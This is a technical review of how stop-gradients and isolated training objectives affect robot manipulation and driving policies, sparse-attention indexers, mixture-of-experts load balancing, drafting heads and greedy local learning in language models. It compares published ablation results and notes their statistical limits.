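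The usual argument for isolation is that it preserves what the backbone already knows, so Hancock and colleagues also used an automatic judge to compare the models' written rationales with references. Under concurrent training with tokens, 64.7% of the isolated model's rationales for ordinary scenes passed, compared with 64.9% of the coupled model's. Without tokens, the isolated model's pass rate was lower, at 56.6% compared with 63.5%. In the staged schedules without tokens, the isolated models were ahead by one or two percentage points, which was within the margin of error. On unusual scenes, neither approach was consistently better, and the margins of error were wide.

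Isolation had no consistent benefit for short explanations of driving, the only kind of language tested. Every version kept training on such explanations, so the test cannot show whether coupling erased other knowledge that the vision-language data did not reinforce.

### Two robot-arm policies

Hancock and colleagues repeated the concurrent experiment with two policies for robot arms, the open model MolmoAct2 and a reimplementation of π0.5. Each policy controlled a simulated arm in three tasks, such as stacking blocks on a tray, with 50 attempts per task. The score counts completed stages, such as reaching an object and lifting it.

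| Training | π0.5 reimplementation | MolmoAct2 |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated, tokens | 19.5% | 22.0% |
| Coupled, tokens | 30.7% | 24.3% |
| Isolated, no tokens | 10.3% | 14.5% |
| Coupled, no tokens | 32.9% | 36.5% |

Coupled models did better in every comparison, with the largest margin when there were no action tokens. Adding action tokens had helped coupled models in driving, but it did not help here. In MolmoAct2, it lowered progress from 36.5% to 24.3%. The action-token loss may compete with the expert's loss for the backbone's capacity, or it may push the backbone towards features that suit the tokenizer better than the expert. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

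Results from published models suggest that the isolated recipe can do better than these figures. The released MolmoAct2, whose backbone learned action tokens before the expert was added, reached 32.9% after a short adaptation to the test tasks. A published version of π0.5 reached 40.0% under another team's test procedure, after training on more than 10,000 hours of robot data, while the reimplementation relied mostly on a 350-hour dataset. A large dataset and a backbone-first schedule may give the token loss enough time to train the backbone.

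The study's main weakness is that it trained each combination only once. A driving run took about 15,000 GPU-hours, which explains the choice, but random variation between runs could account for some of the smaller differences. The margins of error for prediction and rationales reflect only the choice of test scenes. All closed-loop tests were in simulation, with one driving model and two arm models. The large losses from isolation without tokens recur in all three models, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The collision differences with tokens are smaller and need replication.

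### A different connector between backbone and expert

In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) provide evidence from real robots that the connection between the action module and the backbone matters. They attached a 42-million-parameter action module to a 4-billion-parameter backbone and compared three designs, with 50 trials on each of three tasks. They too found that freezing the backbone worked poorly.

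| Connector | Gradient reaches backbone | Action tokens | Mean progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Yes | No | 11.7% |
| Attention | No | Yes | 32.6% |
| Pooled features | Yes | No | 61.4% |

In the first two rows, as Driess and colleagues also found, an attention-based expert works better when the backbone is trained on tokens instead of by the expert's gradient. In the third design, a pooling layer condenses the backbone's tokens into eight short vectors, which set the scale and shift of the activations in each layer of the action module. The action module does not attend to the tokens themselves. This design did best on all three tasks, even though the flow-matching gradient trained the backbone. Allshire and colleagues conclude that such gradients are compatible with a pretrained backbone, given a suitable interface.

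In policies built on CLIP, a smaller image model, attention beat a pooled connector by 58.8% to 47.3%, so pooling is not always the better connector. The pooled design's advantage may therefore come from how it passes gradients into a large pretrained backbone, although the two pooled connectors also differ in how much of the image they retain. Testing an isolated version of the pooled design, trained with action tokens, would have shown whether isolation still helped the backbone.

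They also made the expert's gradient less noisy. Flow matching uses random noise and a random t for every example, so a single draw can give an unrepresentative gradient. Because their action module is tiny, they ran it on eight draws for each pass through the backbone and averaged the gradients, which lengthened a training step by about 1.5%. They describe the method for both coupled designs, so it probably does not explain the gap between them. It can still reduce one possible source of harm without blocking the gradient.

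### Coupled policies with extra action training

Some developers now keep the action tokens but leave out the gradient block. The most prominent example is *Wall-OSS-0.5*, an open policy with just over 4 billion parameters, trained on over a million recorded trajectories from more than 20 types of robot. According to *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026), its backbone learns discrete actions and vision-language tasks while also receiving the flow-matching gradient through attention, in a single training stage. In their summary, the developers call this "gradient-bridged" training. Hancock and colleagues report that the developers found coupling improved the actions even with the other two objectives in place. The recipe corresponds to the combination that made the most progress in the driving tests.

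*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) fits less neatly. Its policy, ERVLA, learns to write out a plan and the robot's intended movements, and has an extra branch that trains the backbone to predict actions directly. The branch does much the same job as action tokens. On LIBERO-Plus, which varies the cameras, lighting and layout of simulated tasks, success rates were:

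| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Coupled, no extra branch | 61.9% |
| Isolated, no extra branch | 76.5% |
| Coupled, with extra branch (ERVLA) | 86.9% |

Without the branch, isolation did much better than coupling, whereas the isolated models of Hancock and colleagues did worst without tokens. One difference is that ERVLA's written reasoning includes movements and coordinates, which could teach the backbone about actions without tokens. In a test with another policy, training on written descriptions of movement raised success from 19.0% to 23.1%. Learning from such text could explain why ERVLA's isolated version did well, but not why coupling did harm, since the coupled version learned from the same text. The comparison also lacks an isolated version with the extra branch, so the 86.9% is not evidence that coupling is better once the branch is there.

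The forward path also affected results in these experiments. ERVLA's expert cannot read the parts of the backbone that serve the extra branch. Letting it read them lowered the success rate from 86.9% to 84.7%, and from 53.2% to 47.2% on a harder benchmark. The paper suggests that with this access, the expert learned to depend on the branch's inputs as a shortcut.

### Which differences in recipe matter

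Much of the apparent conflict between Driess and Hancock comes from measuring different things. The clearest benefit of Knowledge Insulation was in following instructions, such as picking up the requested object when several were within reach. Hancock and colleagues' robot-arm tests used a single fixed instruction for each task, so a policy that ignored language entirely could still score well. Coupling may have improved their policies' movements but made them worse at following instructions, without the tests detecting the decline.

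The experiments also differ in their use of vision-language data. Every model in the Hancock experiments kept training on it, and Driess and colleagues had already found that it could protect language following in a coupled model. Blocking the gradient should add less when the data already provides this protection. The coupled attention model of Allshire and colleagues, which performed so badly, seems to have trained on robot data alone. If so, its action loss was the only influence on the backbone, and nothing counteracted any damage it caused.

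How much blocking the gradient hurts performance also depends on the training schedule. When both parts train concurrently, the isolated expert has to use features that are only beginning to represent actions. If the backbone learns action tokens first, the expert starts with better features, and in driving this removed the difference in progress between models with and without the block. Judging π0.5's staged recipe by the concurrent results alone is therefore misleading.

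One conflict remains after these adjustments. An isolated model with tokens and a coupled model without them made equal progress in concurrent driving. The coupled model did much better in both robot-arm policies, but much worse in the attention-based policies of Allshire and colleagues. Missing vision-language data could explain some of that reversal. The connector could also explain some of it, because the Allshire action module reads only the backbone's last layer, while the experts in the Hancock experiments read every layer. No one has varied these factors one at a time.

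Gradient clipping could also have made the comparison less clear. Hancock and colleagues clip gradients to a norm of 1.0 in all their experiments. If they compute that norm over the whole model, the size of the expert's gradients would affect how much the backbone's gradients are scaled down, and vice versa, even in the isolated runs.

The evidence is strongest against isolating a backbone that has no other way to learn about actions. If the backbone also trains on both action tokens and vision-language data, whether to isolate it depends on the schedule and on whether progress, avoiding collisions or following instructions matters most. A useful next experiment would repeat the four combinations on real robots, with several training runs for each and instructions that change while the scene stays the same.

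## A detached prediction head whose features feed the robot policy

A robot policy that learns only by imitating recorded movements gets no direct signal about which object to touch next. Adding a head that predicts where the gripper will make contact can supply one, but the head's gradient may damage the pretrained backbone. In *Wiring Matters*, An, Wang and colleagues (2026) block that gradient and send the head's internal features to the action expert. Blocking the gradient seems to have protected the policy's ability to follow instructions, but the policy came to depend on what the head computes.

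### How the contact head connects to the policy

The policy joins a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, to a flow-matching action expert that takes input from it at every layer. The action loss trains the whole backbone, unlike in Knowledge Insulation.

The contact labels come from the recorded demonstrations in LIBERO. An and colleagues replay each one in the physics simulator, find the first object the gripper will touch after the current frame, and mark the contact point with a blurred spot on each camera image. For example, the spot stays on a mug while the gripper approaches it, then jumps to the plate where the mug belongs once the gripper holds the mug. Roboticists call this kind of map an affordance map.

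The head takes features from several backbone layers, since early layers hold fine visual detail and late ones hold more about meaning. It also receives a summary of the instruction, because the image comes before the text in the backbone's input, so the image features can't contain information from the text. The head combines these inputs in stages and outputs a heatmap of the expected contact.

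The policy doesn't use the heatmap. A learned matrix W, the bridge, takes a feature r from an intermediate stage of the head and adds it to the visual features v that the action expert reads:

v′ = v + W r

The feature r has one vector for each patch of the image, so every patch carries the head's computation about that location.

### Which parameters each loss can change

Let H be the backbone's features, e the instruction summary and A the true contact map. With a for the true actions and ε for noise, as in the previous section, the two losses are

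contact loss = cross-entropy between head(sg(H), e) and A

action loss = ‖expert(noisy actions, v′) − (a − ε)‖²

Training minimises the action loss plus λ times the contact loss.

| Parameters | Contact loss | Action loss |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | Blocked | Trains them |
| Head, up to r | Trains them | Unclear |
| Head, after r | Trains them | No path |
| Bridge W | No path | Trains them |
| Action expert | No path | Trains them |

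The unclear entry affects whether the head can be called "detached". By the chain rule, the action loss's gradient on r is its gradient on v′ multiplied by the transpose of W. The equations show no stop-gradient on r, so as written, the action loss would also train the part of the head that computes r. The stop-gradient on H would keep that gradient from reaching the backbone through the head. But An and colleagues list only the backbone and the action expert as trained by the action loss. If the gradient does reach the head, r could drift from describing the next contact towards whatever lowers the action loss.

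They report that results hardly depended on λ. That would make sense if only the contact loss trained the head, since an optimizer such as Adam largely cancels a constant rescaling of the loss, but it doesn't prove that this was the case. *Afford-VLA* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) deliberately lets the action loss's gradient reach its affordance head, so that the head can learn which regions are useful for acting. Its ablations don't test the effect of that gradient separately.

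A smaller unresolved issue is the instruction summary e, which comes from the instruction's token embeddings. The equation puts no stop-gradient on e, although the text states that the contact loss updates only the head.

### Damage to instruction following

LIBERO has four suites of ten tasks, and each model attempted each task 50 times. The table gives success rates in percent. "Added" bridges use the formula above, while "mixed" bridges join v and r and pass both through a learned matrix.

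| Policy | Object | Spatial | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No head | 98.0 | 98.6 | 90.6 | 85.2 | 93.1 |
| Head, gradient reaches backbone | 100.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 88.0 | 85.5 |
| Blocked, mixed, starts at zero | 99.4 | 98.2 | 94.8 | 82.6 | 93.8 |
| Blocked, added, starts at zero | 98.8 | 96.8 | 93.4 | 85.2 | 93.6 |
| Blocked, mixed, starts random | 98.0 | 99.6 | 96.0 | 89.4 | 95.8 |
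| Blocked, added, starts random | 98.8 | 98.4 | 96.2 | 91.4 | 96.2 |

Letting the contact gradient into the backbone lowered the policy's score by 28.6 points on Goal and 6.6 on Spatial, but did not lower it on Object or Long. These suites differ in how much the robot needs its instruction. All ten Goal tasks take place in the same scene (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026, *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*), so the robot can identify the task only from the instruction. In Long, the robot can mostly infer the task from the scene. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removed the instruction from a small policy. Success on Goal fell from 95.8% to 9.2%, and no other suite lost more than 11.2 points. The largest loss in the table is also on Goal, which suggests that the policy became worse at following instructions, not at moving.

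The size of the damage is less certain. The 85.5% comes from a preliminary configuration, and An and colleagues report neither a matching baseline nor which bridge it used, so the 10.7-point gap to the best policy may partly reflect other changes. They also mention preliminary experiments in which Goal fell from 94% to below 32%, a much larger drop than the one in the table. All four scores in that row are even whole numbers, which would be expected with 50 attempts per suite but unlikely with 500. Even with 50 attempts, the drop on Goal would be hard to attribute to chance.

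Other systems let affordance gradients into the backbone and do well, so An and colleagues go too far, as a general rule, in calling the stop-gradient a precondition for the head to help. Yu, You and colleagues (2026) report 95.8% on LIBERO with one such system, AffordanceVLA. They conjecture that affordance training preserves instruction following because it stays closer to vision and language than the action loss does. In real-robot tests with the same view of a drawer, AffordanceVLA carried out "pick" and "close" instructions in 86.7% and 100% of trials, against 46.7% and 40.0% for π0.

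AffordanceVLA first trains its affordance module on 8.8 million examples with the backbone frozen, so the gradients that later reach the backbone come from a module that already works, whereas the contact head in *Wiring Matters* starts untrained. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because in *DeVA* (Zhang, Khose and colleagues, 2026) the affordance and depth losses train the backbone from the first step, and that policy scores 99.0%. DeVA's backbone was built to generate video, so it may have had less language ability to lose.

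### Why a bridge that starts at zero can stay unused

With the backbone protected, the bridge's starting values mattered most. Random values beat zeros by 2.0 points for the mixed bridge and 2.7 for the added one. The two random-start bridges differed by only half a point, which could easily be due to chance with 2,000 attempts per model.

Most engineers would have initialized the connection to zero rather than randomly. *Zero-Gated Cross-Attention* (2026) gives the usual reason: a random connection disturbs the pretrained features from the first step, and early training then has to undo the disturbance. That argument applies to a frozen backbone, whereas the backbone here can adapt to the disturbance and seems to have done so.

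In a toy version, the action expert needs the value 1 and receives u + w × r, where u is the backbone's feature, w is the bridge, and r is always 1. Training has already brought u to 0.9. The loss is half the squared error, and gradient descent moves u and w by equal amounts until their sum is 1.

| Bridge starts at | Initial loss | Final u | Final w | Output if r becomes 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
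| 0 | 0.005 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Starting from zero, the bridge stops growing at 0.05 because there is no error left for it to correct. Starting from 0.5, it makes the loss much worse at first, and the backbone's feature then shrinks to compensate. The real policies behaved similarly. Bridges that started at zero ended at a few percent of the strength of the direct path. With random starts, the action loss began about ten times higher and recovered within a few hundred steps, and the bridge ended at full strength.

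A bridge that starts at zero is therefore neglected but can still learn, since its gradient is the error times r. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (2026) shows that a new branch gets stuck if it contains two multipliers in series and both start at zero. Each one's gradient is multiplied by the other, so neither can change. In the paper's experiment, such a branch was still at exactly zero after 590 steps. When only the gate started at zero, it had reached just 0.007.

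The two-by-two test lacks a control with the same head and bridge but the contact loss switched off. The random-start bridge adds a new pathway as well as information about contact, and the action loss may be able to train that pathway. The control would show how much of the 3.1-point gain over the headless policy comes from predicting contact.

### Zeroing the head's feature

To test whether a trained policy uses the head, An and colleagues replaced r with zeros while the robot was running. This changed almost nothing for the mixed bridge that started at zero, with Goal going from 94.8% to 95.6% and Long from 82.6% to 83.2%. Because this policy had still beaten the headless one by 4.2 points on Goal, they concluded that the head helped during training, by changing how the action expert learned. With one training run per design, the 4.2-point gain may also be ordinary variation between runs.

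With a random-start bridge, zeroing r cut success on Goal by 28 points, about as much as letting the contact gradient reach the backbone did. The 28-point figure also comes from preliminary experiments, not from the final 96.2% policy. The stop-gradient kept the contact loss from changing the backbone, but the prediction head still influenced the policy through the forward path. The action loss trained the backbone and the action expert to work with r present, and without r the policy failed on many of the same tasks.

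Setting r to zero shows that a policy needs r, but not that it uses the information r carries about contact. In the toy version, r is always 1 and carries no information, yet setting it to zero still spoils the output. Replacing r with its average value, or with the r from a different instruction, would distinguish needing r from using its information.

### True contact maps as an input

An and colleagues trained a version of the policy that received the true map of the next contact point as a third image, and success fell from 94.0% to 88.3%, a drop they report as 5.6 points. Success hardly changed on Object and Spatial, but it fell 5.5 points on Goal and 19 on Long. They think the map became a shortcut that competed with the instruction, and that a policy has to learn to predict contact itself to benefit.

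The result makes it unlikely that the head helps simply by telling the policy where to go. The head reads the same image and instruction as the rest of the policy, so it can only put existing information in a more convenient form. But the broader conclusion doesn't follow, because the test also changed the form of the signal and where it entered. In *Direct Action-Head Injection of A Grounded 3D Point*, Tsai, Jhang and colleagues (2026) gave a policy the true location of its target on LIBERO-PRO, a harder version of the benchmark. They used tasks where the instruction names a different object from the one in training. Success rose from 31.2% to 38.5% when they wrote the location into the prompt as 3D coordinates, and to 77.5% when they fed the 3D offset from the gripper directly into the action module. Wang and colleagues also saw a small gain from externally supplied affordances, from 95.4%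 to 96.5%.

The true maps may also be a problem, because in training their labels come from looking ahead in a recording. A robot acting on its own has no such recording, so the simulator must work out the "next contact" some other way. After a fumbled grasp, the result may not match anything the policy saw in training.

### What a wrong prediction would do

If the head picks the wrong one of two bowls, the feature r carries that choice to the action expert at every layer. The expert also receives the backbone's own features, so it could in principle correct the error, but little in its training encouraged this. On held-out frames, the head's predictions landed within a few pixels of the true contact point, even with duplicate objects in view. An and colleagues never feed the policy a wrong prediction, so we don't know how closely its actions would follow one.

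Policies with other kinds of intermediate output do follow mistakes in that output. Trinh and colleagues studied a robot policy that writes out its reasoning before it acts. When they swapped the object names in that text and left the instruction correct, success on Goal fell by 20.8 points. In one example, the robot was told to turn on the stove but picked up the cream cheese named in the altered text. *FIT-MAC* (2026) describes a robot whose vision-language model chose the wrong bowl, and the controller grasped it. Training on imperfect features may help a little. When AffordanceVLA's affordance features were randomly disturbed during training, success on the altered scenes of LIBERO-Plus rose from 61.3% to 62.9%.

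LIBERO is a poor benchmark for finding such failures, because its test scenes closely resemble the training data and the head is rarely wrong there. *Wiring Matters* tests only on LIBERO, with one backbone and one training run per design. High LIBERO scores don't require a large pretrained model, since Chen and colleagues' policy averages 97.0% with 49 million parameters and no vision-language model. They are also weak evidence that a policy will work in other conditions. In tests by Tsai and colleagues, π0 averaged 97.8% on the Object and Spatial suites, 32.2% when the instruction named a different object, and 5.9% when the objects had moved. A contact head would probably make more mistakes in those conditions too, and a policy that had learned to rely on it would act on those mistakes.

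## Separately trained parts inside language models

Some language models also contain small parts that learn from their own losses. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes a model in which one such part, the indexer, chooses which earlier tokens the main attention reads. A stop-gradient keeps the indexer's loss from training the rest of the model, but the indexer's choices affect everything the model computes afterwards.

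### How the indexer learns

In ordinary attention, each token compares itself with every earlier token, so the cost grows with the square of the text's length. DeepSeek-V3.2 handles texts of up to 128,000 tokens, but each token attends to at most 2,048 earlier ones. The indexer is a cheap scoring network that picks them. For the current token t, its score for an earlier token s is

I(t, s) = Σⱼ w(t, j) × ReLU(q(t, j) · k(s))

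Here q and k are short vectors computed from the model's features for the two tokens, w is the weight given to each indexer head j, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

The indexer needs its own loss because picking the highest scores is a discrete step. A tiny change in a score usually leaves the chosen set as it was, so the language-modelling loss, which measures how well the model predicts the next token, sends no useful gradient back through the choice. DeepSeek instead trains the indexer to imitate the main attention. It sums the main attention weights for each token over all heads and rescales them to add up to 1, which gives a target distribution p. The loss is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

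indexer loss = Σₜ KL(p(t) ‖ softmax(I(t)))

DeepSeek detaches the indexer's input, so this loss trains only the indexer, and the language-modelling loss alone trains the main model. Training starts from a finished model with ordinary attention and has two stages:

1. In the warm-up, every token still attends to all earlier ones. DeepSeek freezes everything except the indexer and trains it for 1,000 steps, on 2.1 billion tokens.
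2. In the sparse stage, the main attention reads only the selected tokens. The indexer and the main model both train for 15,000 steps, on 943.7 billion tokens, and the indexer's loss covers only the selected tokens.

The main model can still be trained when the indexer is detached, as *Native Position Reindexing for Sparse Attention* (2026) points out about a similar design. *Position-Skipped Distillation of Sparse-Attention Indexers* (2026) uses the warm-up arrangement, with a frozen language model as the teacher.

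In the sparse stage, the indexer and the main model influence each other through the forward pass. The indexer determines what the main attention reads, which changes the model's predictions and therefore the gradient of the language-modelling loss. The main model supplies the indexer's input features and its training target.

This loop can preserve a mistake. Suppose the main attention would give three earlier tokens, A, B and C, weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but the indexer can select only two and wrongly selects A and C. The main attention then divides its weight between them, about 0.86 to 0.14. If the indexer's scores for A and C have the same proportions, its loss is zero even though B is missing. The language-modelling loss also trains the main model to predict text without B. The score for B may still change, because the same parameters score every token, but the loss doesn't directly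 raise it. The warm-up makes such mistakes less likely because its loss covers all the tokens.

DeepSeek saw no substantial decline from the previous model on short or long texts, and the new model scored four points higher on one independent long-text test. These comparisons measure the effect of sparse attention as a whole, not of the stop-gradient alone.

### Removing the stop-gradient from the indexer

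In *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) did test the stop-gradient. Their indexer selects blocks of 128 tokens but learns from much the same loss. In a pilot model with 10 billion parameters, they let the gradient of that loss pass through the indexer's input into the main model. When the indexer's loss had a large weight, occasional gradient spikes made the language-modelling loss diverge within a few hundred steps. With a smaller weight, training was stable, but scores on short-text benchmarks gradually fell. Stopping the gradient at the indexer's input solved both problems.

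Lai and colleagues think the scores fell because the main model simplified its attention, which made it easier for the indexer to imitate. The indexer's loss would then improve without the indexer getting better at finding useful tokens, a case of cross-objective gaming. But they report losses, gradient sizes and benchmark scores, not how simple the attention became. Their loss also treats the target as a constant, so its gradient contains no term that directly rewards a simpler target. Ordinary interference with the shared features could also explain the decline.

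Lai and colleagues also tried letting the language-modelling loss train the indexer, by adding an attention output from the indexer to the layer's output. An indexer trained only this way preserved short-text ability but was poor at finding information in long texts. An indexer trained only by imitation was weak on short texts instead, and combining the two signals worked best. These runs had no warm-up and apparently no stop-gradient on the indexer's input, which may have contributed to the short-text weakness. Once they added a warm-up, the extra output brought no consistent benefit, so their final design isolates the indexer. A 109-billion-parameter model trained this way scored about as well as one with ordinary attention, for example 67.2 against 67.0 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

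The warm-up helped because an untrained indexer selects almost at random. The main model then reads uninformative tokens, which slows its learning and gives the indexer a poor target. But a warm-up may not be essential in every design. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) trained its model with sparse attention from the start, on 45 trillion tokens, and reports no instability. In the second half of that model's layers, one indexer limits the later ones to at most 16,384 candidates, so they cannot select a token it omits.

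### Balancing experts with a loss or a bias

Many large language models are mixtures of experts, in which most layers contain many subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each layer has 384 experts, and each token goes to six, plus one that processes every token. The router scores the experts for each token, and the scores also set how much each chosen expert's output counts.

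Without intervention, routers tend to overuse a few experts. *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) describes how better-trained experts attract more tokens, which leaves the rest undertrained and sustains the imbalance. When the experts run on different devices, the others also have to wait for the busiest one.

The standard remedy is an auxiliary loss,

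balance loss = α Σᵢ fᵢ Pᵢ

where fᵢ is the number of tokens that expert i received, divided by an equal share, and Pᵢ is its average score. The count fᵢ has no gradient, so the gradient on Pᵢ is simply α fᵢ. With two experts and 75% of the tokens going to the first, f is 1.5 for the first and 0.5 for the second, and the loss pushes the first expert's scores down three times as hard. Because the router computes the scores from the main model's features, the gradient also trains the main model. As *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) notes, this can hurt the main task when balancing conflicts with letting experts specialise.

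Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, found that a large auxiliary-loss weight α noticeably worsened language modelling and a small one left the load uneven. Their alternative gives each expert a bias, which the router adds to that expert's score only when choosing experts. The weight on the expert's output still comes from the original score. After each batch, a fixed rule lowers the bias of every overloaded expert by 0.001 and raises the bias of every underloaded one by the same amount.

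Suppose a token scores 0.62 for an overloaded expert and 0.60 for an underloaded one, and only one can process it. After 11 batches, the biased scores are 0.609 and 0.611, so the token goes to the second expert, though no balancing gradient has changed the features or the original scores.

Wang and colleagues compared the two methods in models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. The last column shows how far the busiest expert's load exceeded the average.

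| Model | Balancing method | Perplexity | Excess load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Auxiliary loss | 9.56 | 72% |
| 1 billion | Bias | 9.50 | 4% |
| 3 billion | Auxiliary loss | 7.97 | 52% |
| 3 billion | Bias | 7.92 | 4% |

Load balance improves substantially, while the language-modelling loss falls by only about 0.006 at both sizes. Some of this small quality gain may come from the better balance, which gives more experts enough tokens to learn from. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) also reports better performance with the bias than with the auxiliary loss alone.

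Without a gradient, the bias still influences the main model. Moving a token to another expert changes the layer's output and the examples that both experts learn from.

Expert Choice, another method that balances load without a balancing gradient, can leak information about future tokens. It gives every expert the same number of tokens, but whether an expert receives a given token then depends on the tokens that come later. Wang and colleagues calculate that in a nine-layer model with 16 experts and an average of two per token, the assignments could leak 50 bits per token, enough to identify the next token. The language-modelling loss could therefore fall without the model getting better at prediction. To avoid this leak, their own rule sets each bias from earlier batches, never from the text the model is currently processing.

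DeepSeek has kept the bias method in its later models, including the one in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), but always with a small auxiliary loss to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, that loss has a weight of 0.0001, and text and image tokens have separate biases because the total load could be balanced even if the load from either type was not. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) found that updating the biases in fixed steps did not keep the experts well balanced in a brain-imaging model, and used steps proportional to the imbalance instead.

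### Heads that predict further ahead

Some language models have extra heads that predict tokens beyond the next one. These heads can speed up text generation through speculative decoding, in which they draft several tokens using little compute and the main model checks them together instead of producing them one at a time.

*Medusa* (2024) proposed two ways to train such heads. Medusa-1 freezes the main model and trains only the heads, each on its own prediction error, so the main model's predictions cannot change. This took about five hours on a single GPU for a model with 7 billion parameters. Medusa-2 trains the main model together with the heads, which can make the heads significantly more accurate. The main model's features can then adapt to carry more information about later tokens, but the heads' gradient could also interfere with next-token prediction.

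DeepSeek-V3 instead used joint training to improve the main model itself. An extra module predicts tokens further ahead, which, according to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, gives the model more to learn from each text and may lead it to prepare its features for later tokens. The module shares the main model's input and output layers, and engineers can discard it after training or use it for speculative decoding. *DeepSeek-V4* kept this arrangement.

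Three months later, DeepSeek dropped that module and pretrained the main model of *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* without one. It then froze the main model and trained a separate drafting module, DSpark, which proposes five tokens at a time. Both parts learned during the fine-tuning that followed, but a stop-gradient kept DSpark's loss from training the main model. Because the main model's features change during this stage, a drafter that stopped learning would gradually become less accurate.

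Current practice therefore includes both designs. Comparing these two models can't show which design is better, because the models differ in many other ways. If the goal is only to generate text faster, isolation has a clear advantage, because a poor draft then only wastes time and its gradient can't damage the main model. Joint training makes more sense when the extra prediction is supposed to teach the main model something.

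### Cutting a language model into isolated blocks

Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, applied isolation to the whole model. They cut a language model into K blocks of equal depth and put a stop-gradient at every boundary. If Fₖ is block k and hₖ its output, then

hₖ = Fₖ(sg(hₖ₋₁))

Each block except the last has a temporary head that predicts the next token from hₖ, and the head's loss trains only that block and the head. The last block trains on the model's real output. After training, the engineer discards the temporary heads.

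The design is meant for training one model across many weakly connected computers. Each computer holds one block and never waits for a gradient from the next. Splitting a 400-million-parameter model into four blocks cut the memory needed per computer from 29.2 GiB to between 14.5 and 15.8 GiB.

Moon and colleagues trained models of two sizes, each on the same number of tokens as an ordinary model. With ordinary training, the language-modelling loss was 2.771 for the smaller model and 2.418 for the larger. The table shows how much higher the loss was for their models.

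| Temporary heads | 125M, two blocks | 125M, four blocks | 400M, two blocks | 400M, four blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, next token | 0.046 | 0.132 | 0.041 | 0.112 |
| With a Transformer layer, next token | 0.028 | 0.078 | 0.032 | 0.075 |
| Same, but first head predicts two tokens | 0.017 | 0.074 | 0.027 | 0.062 |

Every gap more than doubled when the number of blocks went from two to four. Even the best four-block model had a perplexity about 6% higher than a model trained the ordinary way.

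The losses of the individual blocks suggest why. When the model had four blocks, the first predicted the next token almost as well as the whole model. Moon and colleagues call this "representation myopia", meaning that each block learns to predict the next token by itself and does little to prepare features for the blocks after it.

For example, suppose the first block can pass on only two of three yes-or-no facts about a text. The first fact alone predicts the next word 60% of the time. The other two are useless individually, but whether they match determines the next word exactly. If the temporary head can't compare facts, the local loss favours keeping the first fact, so the block drops at least one of the other two. A later block could have compared them, but it doesn't receive both. In ordinary training, the later block's gradient would reach the first block and favour keeping the pair,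 but isolation stops that gradient. Robot policies can similarly lose a useful signal when isolation leaves the backbone with no training on actions.

The example also suggests why a stronger head might help, since a head that could compare the facts would favour keeping both. In the experiments, adding a Transformer layer to the heads closed 22% to 41% of the gap. Every block's loss fell, but the later blocks still added little. Moon and colleagues caution that the block losses are consistent with myopia but do not directly show that a block discarded information.

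Changing the local objective had mixed effects. Training the first head to predict the next two tokens reduced the gap, perhaps because the first block then kept information that later blocks could use. Training every temporary head this way made four-block models worse than predicting only the next token, with gaps of 0.082 and 0.086 at the two sizes. Few layers remain near the end of the model to benefit from the extra information, and predicting the second token, which is harder, competes with predicting the next one. The differences at 400 million parameters are well above the measured run-to-run variation of about 0.0025, but those at 125 million are closer to it.

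A contrastive objective did much worse. It trained the first block to pick out, from several alternatives, its own features for a later point in the text, much like the objective that worked for the isolated encoders of Stooke and colleagues. In the first version, the alternatives came from the same text, so the block could identify the right one by position alone. The block's local loss fell to about 0.28, compared with 8.3 for guessing, while the whole model's loss stalled at about 7.25.

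Moon and colleagues then took the alternatives from the same position in other texts and added next-token prediction to the local objective. The block learned to recognise which document the features came from, which again did not require predicting the upcoming text. The gap was 0.154 with a single boundary, larger than the 0.132 for small next-token heads with three boundaries. The final block's loss could not correct either shortcut because the stop-gradient kept it from training the block that learned them.

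Each configuration ran only once, apart from one repeat, and 400 million parameters is small for a language model. Matching the number of tokens also favours local learning, because the temporary heads need extra computation. In the larger four-block models, they increased training computation by between 27% and 66%, which could have been used to train the ordinary models on more text.

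## Concept predictors read by a label predictor

Concept bottleneck models are designed to discard information in one layer, whereas the language model's early blocks lost information that later blocks needed when a stop-gradient separated them. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have named, such as a bird's wing colour, and then predicts a label, such as the species, from those concepts alone. If the layer holds only the named concepts, a person can see why the model chose a label and correct any concept it got wrong. Blocking the label loss from the concept predictor stops training from changing the concepts to suit the label, but the concept scores still contain other information about the image, which the label predictor can learn to use.

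### Three ways to train the two parts

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) compares three schemes for training a concept predictor g, which turns an image x into concept scores, and a label predictor f, which turns those scores into a label.

- Joint training minimises the label loss of f(g(x)) plus λ times the concept loss of g(x), so the label loss trains both parts.
- Sequential training first trains g on the concept loss alone, then trains f on g's scores. The label loss never reaches g, just as if a stop-gradient separated them.
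- Independent training treats g the same way but trains f on the true concepts from the dataset. The label predictor receives predicted scores only when the model is in use.

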